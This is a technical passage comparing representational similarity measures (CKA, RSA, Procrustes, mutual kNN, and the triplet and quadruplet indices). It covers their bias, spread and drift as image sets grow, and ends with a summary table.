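Chance agreement at k = 10 is only about 0.01 with 1,024 items, and correcting for it changes the scores by at most 0.009, so a falling chance level does not fully explain the drop. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models kept far higher scores on a larger set, between 0.35 and 0.62. The image and text models therefore seem to agree on broad categories but disagree on which items within a category are most alike, much like the two layers in the table above.

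Even the small amount of agreement left on the largest sets may be an overestimate. Koepke and colleagues removed near-duplicates before searching, but most of the single nearest neighbours that still matched were duplicates they had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

Even when k is proportional to M, some changes to the set can still affect the score. Koepke and colleagues used collections with up to 11 generated captions for each photograph, or 12 generated images for each caption. As they added versions of the same item on one side, agreement fell at k = 1, k = 10 and k = M/100. An image's nearest neighbours were increasingly other images made from the same caption, while a caption's nearest neighbours still belonged to other images. Scores stayed stable with a variant that lets k depend on how crowded the neighbourhood is and treats all versions of an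 item as one.

### The case for mutual kNN

Koepke and colleagues recount that Huh and colleagues, who proposed the hypothesis, found only a "weak trend of alignment between models" with CKA and so introduced mutual kNN, a local measure of neighbourhood overlap. Gröger and colleagues later strengthened the case for a local measure by showing that the trend with language-model capability remains after null calibration for mutual kNN but not for debiased CKA.

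Koepke and colleagues object that ten neighbours out of 1,024 are not very local. On the million-item set, the trend disappeared with k = 10 and came back with k = M/100. Gröger and colleagues' measurements still hold, but they concern the nearest 1% of items. They are evidence that stronger language models agree better with image models about coarse groupings, but not that the models are converging on the same fine detail.

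Mutual kNN can also be high when two representations differ greatly beyond their local neighbourhoods. Soares and colleagues give an example with three tight, well-separated clusters. Moving one cluster to the other side of the space leaves every image's neighbours within its cluster unchanged, so mutual kNN stays at 1 when k covers only those neighbours. Linear CKA can be insensitive to changes within a cluster. If two clusters are very far apart, swapping images within one of them barely lowers CKA.

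### CKA and RSA on a growing set

Koepke and colleagues also measured linear CKA and RSA between an image model's responses to ImageNet photographs and a language model's responses to 500-word captions, as they enlarged the set from 1 to 49 photographs per class. Both stayed stable, as did mutual kNN with k = M/100, but mutual kNN with a fixed k fell.

This comparison is a useful test of drift because it used the same models and images for every measure. It doesn't show how the measures differ in spread across redraws, and it leaves out Procrustes.

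The results also show why a measure's spread should be judged against the size of the difference being studied. CKA between image and text models was 83–92% of its level between two image models, while the figure for RSA was only 51–58%. Relative to the level between image models, the gap between agreement within and across the two kinds of data is thus several times larger in RSA. If both measures had the same spread relative to that level, RSA would need far fewer images to detect the gap.

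The gap is smaller in CKA because CKA gives most weight to the strongest shared directions. In these models, three principal directions carried 80% of the CKA weight. When Koepke and colleagues kept only those three, RSA between the image and text models was 0.75. It fell to 0.55 as they restored the weaker directions, whose ordering is consistent within each model but differs between models. RSA's greater sensitivity to these weaker directions doesn't help a researcher who is interested only in the coarse layout.

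### Triplet and quadruplet indices

The two indices that Soares and colleagues propose use only the order of distances. The Triplet Similarity Index (TSI) is the share of all image triplets for which both layers agree on whether the first image is closer to the second or to the third. The Quadruplet Similarity Index (QSI) uses four different images and compares the distance between one pair with the distance between the other.

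For the two one-unit layers in the earlier worked example, 20 of the 30 triplets agree, so TSI is 0.67. QSI is 14 out of 15, or 0.93. Without the fifth image, TSI falls to 0.33 and QSI to 0.67, so with only five images these measures also depend heavily on a single image. But neither index would have changed if both layers had responded to the fifth image with 1000 instead of 10.

In larger samples, a few images can't change the scores much. Altering one image in 1,000 affects 0.3% of the triplets, so it changes TSI by at most 0.003. In the earlier example where two unrelated layers shared a strong response to one image in 1,000, CKA was 0.99, but TSI would be about 0.50.

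Soares and colleagues tested how outliers affect the scores by taking two identical tables and moving 2% of the images in one of them far away in random directions. They did this with both artificial data and responses from a vision model. CKA and mutual kNN dropped almost to zero, while TSI stayed at about 0.94 or above. Mutual kNN did badly partly because they used raw inner products to find neighbours, which makes an image with an enormous response look close to many others. Scaling all responses to the same length, as Koepke and colleagues do, should prevent most of that. TSI's robustness is a drawback if the unusual images matter, because a real disagreement on 2% of images can lower the score by no more than 0.06.

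The indices also have a fixed chance level. If two layers are unrelated and ties are negligible, any comparison of distances agrees half the time, so the average score is 0.5 for any number of images or units. Soares and colleagues checked this with independent random tables, first varying the number of rows with 500 columns, then the number of columns with 1,000 rows. TSI and QSI stayed near 0.5, while CKA, SVCCA and PWCCA ranged over nearly the whole scale and at some sizes gave unrelated tables scores that would indicate they were almost identical.

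That simulation appears to have used plug-in CKA. Soares and colleagues define CKA with plug-in HSIC and use the corrected estimator only when they split data into batches. For 500 independent units, plug-in CKA is expected to be about 0.83 with 100 images and 0.33 with 1,000, whereas debiased CKA would have averaged about zero at both sizes. The simulation therefore demonstrates a known bias again and gives no reason to prefer the ordinal indices to debiased CKA.

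Soares and colleagues use the same sensitivity to explain a later result. They compared images with text labels in three sizes of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. TSI and QSI rose with model size, but CKA dropped between the medium and large versions, which have 512 and 768 units. Something else probably caused the drop, because the comparison used the corrected batch estimator, and extra width would have raised a plug-in score.

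### Error bounds for the ordinal indices

TSI and QSI are averages over sets of different images, so they are unbiased at every sample size. Each comparison contributes either 0 or 1, which allows a simple bound on the error. The probability that TSI differs from its population value by ε or more is at most

2 · exp( −2 · (M/3) · ε² )

with M/3 rounded down. The bound treats M images as if they supplied only M/3 separate triplets. For QSI, M/4 takes the place of M/3.

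| Images | 95% margin for TSI | 95% margin for QSI |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±0.07 | ±0.09 |
| 10,000 | ±0.02 | ±0.03 |
| 100,000 | ±0.007 | ±0.009 |

The bound doesn't depend on the number of units or the size of their responses. Unlike the guarantees for shape distance and CKD, it gives a usable margin at ordinary sample sizes.

The guaranteed margin of error is less impressive when compared with the range of scores. Most scores lie between 0.5, which is chance, and 1, and many interesting ones are near 0.5. For example, Soares and colleagues illustrate an image–text comparison with a score of 0.57, only 0.07 above chance. With 1,000 images, the guaranteed margin is about as large as that difference. The true spread may be much smaller, but we would need a bootstrap to check.

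The indices are easy to compute on a large image set because a random sample of triplets is enough. About 18,500 triplets bring the estimate within 0.01 of the score from all triplets with 95% probability, whatever the number of images. Drawing more triplets from the same 1,000 images reduces only the error from skipping triplets, not the error from having only 1,000 images.

### How the ordinal indices relate to RSA

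The step from RSA to these indices is smaller than their names suggest. RSA can use Kendall's tau instead of Spearman correlation to compare the two lists of distances. Soares and colleagues show that, after rescaling to run from 0 to 1 and adjusting for ties, this version of RSA equals

4/(M + 1) · TSI + (M − 3)/(M + 1) · QSI

With 1,000 images, QSI has 99.6% of the weight. QSI is therefore almost the same thing as RSA with Kendall's tau.

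Ordinary RSA with Spearman correlation shares some of the advantages. Ranks limit the effect of extreme responses, and the chance level is fixed. Shuffling one layer's images in every possible way pairs each of its distances with each distance of the other layer equally often, so the correlations average exactly zero. This holds for any number of images and units, so RSA doesn't need the correction that CKA does.

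TSI and QSI also mostly measure global structure. A perfect TSI requires perfect mutual kNN at every k, but an imperfect TSI depends more on large neighbourhoods than on small ones. If the layers in the example with 100 categories also agree on the distances between categories, their disagreement within categories affects only the 1% of triplets whose second and third images share a category. TSI is then about 0.995 at any sample size, while mutual kNN with k = 10 would fall to 0.001 on a million images. TSI is more stable here because the detail on which the layers differ barely affects it.

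### An indirect ranking

No published test appears to apply CKA, RSA and Procrustes to the same redrawn sets of images and report the bias and relative spread of each. Khaous and Wisniewski applied all three to the same vowels, but they compared the rankings that the measures produced. Two measures can produce similar rankings and still differ in how much their scores vary between samples. Xiong and colleagues write that they have no analysis of CKA or Procrustes as complete as their analysis of CKD. Soares and colleagues expect other measures to converge more slowly than theirs, but do not prove it.

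Any ranking of these measures has to combine results from different models, images and sample sizes. For whole layers of artificial networks and 10,000 or more images, debiased linear CKA, RSA and the ordinal indices are best supported, since they have little or no bias and seem to drift little. RSA and the ordinal indices have an advantage when a few images produce very large responses. Plug-in Procrustes ranks lower for wide layers because its bias fades slowly. CKD is unbiased and its variance is the best understood, but it depends on response size, which makes it hard to compare with the others. Mutual kNN with fixed k is the least suitable for comparing results from image sets of different sizes.

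| Measure | Bias at small M | Spread across redraws | Drift as M grows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA, plug-in | Upward, worst in layers with many effective dimensions | Can be very small around a wrong value | Falls, with bias shrinking as 1/M | Debias |
| Linear CKA, debiased | Slight | Larger than plug-in for unrelated layers; large if a few images dominate | Little | More images; check for dominant images |
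| CKA with narrow RBF kernel | Strongly upward if plug-in | Larger than linear CKA, even with three times the images | Settled at about 30,000 ImageNet images, against 10,000 for linear CKA | Debias; more images or a wider kernel |
| RSA (Spearman) | None for unrelated layers | Large with few items; ranks limit outliers | Little from 1,000 to 49,000 ImageNet images | More images; bootstrap |
| Procrustes cosine, plug-in | Upward, worst in wide layers | Small | Falls slowly, as 1/√M for unrelated layers | Many more images than units |
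| Procrustes cosine, moment estimator | Small, within a chosen limit | Large | Little | More images |
| CKD | None in the squared distance | For whole layers, falls as 1/√M, or as 1/M when CKD is near zero | None on average | More images, and more units if they are a sample |
| Mutual kNN, fixed k | Chance level of k/(M − 1) | No direct test | Can be large, because the target changes | Make k proportional to M |
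| Mutual kNN, k = M/100 | Chance level of about 0.01 | No direct test | Little | Remove near-duplicates |
| TSI and QSI | None; unrelated layers average 0.5 | Within ±0.07 (TSI) or ±0.09 (QSI) at M = 1,000, with 95% probability | None on average | More images, not just more triplets |
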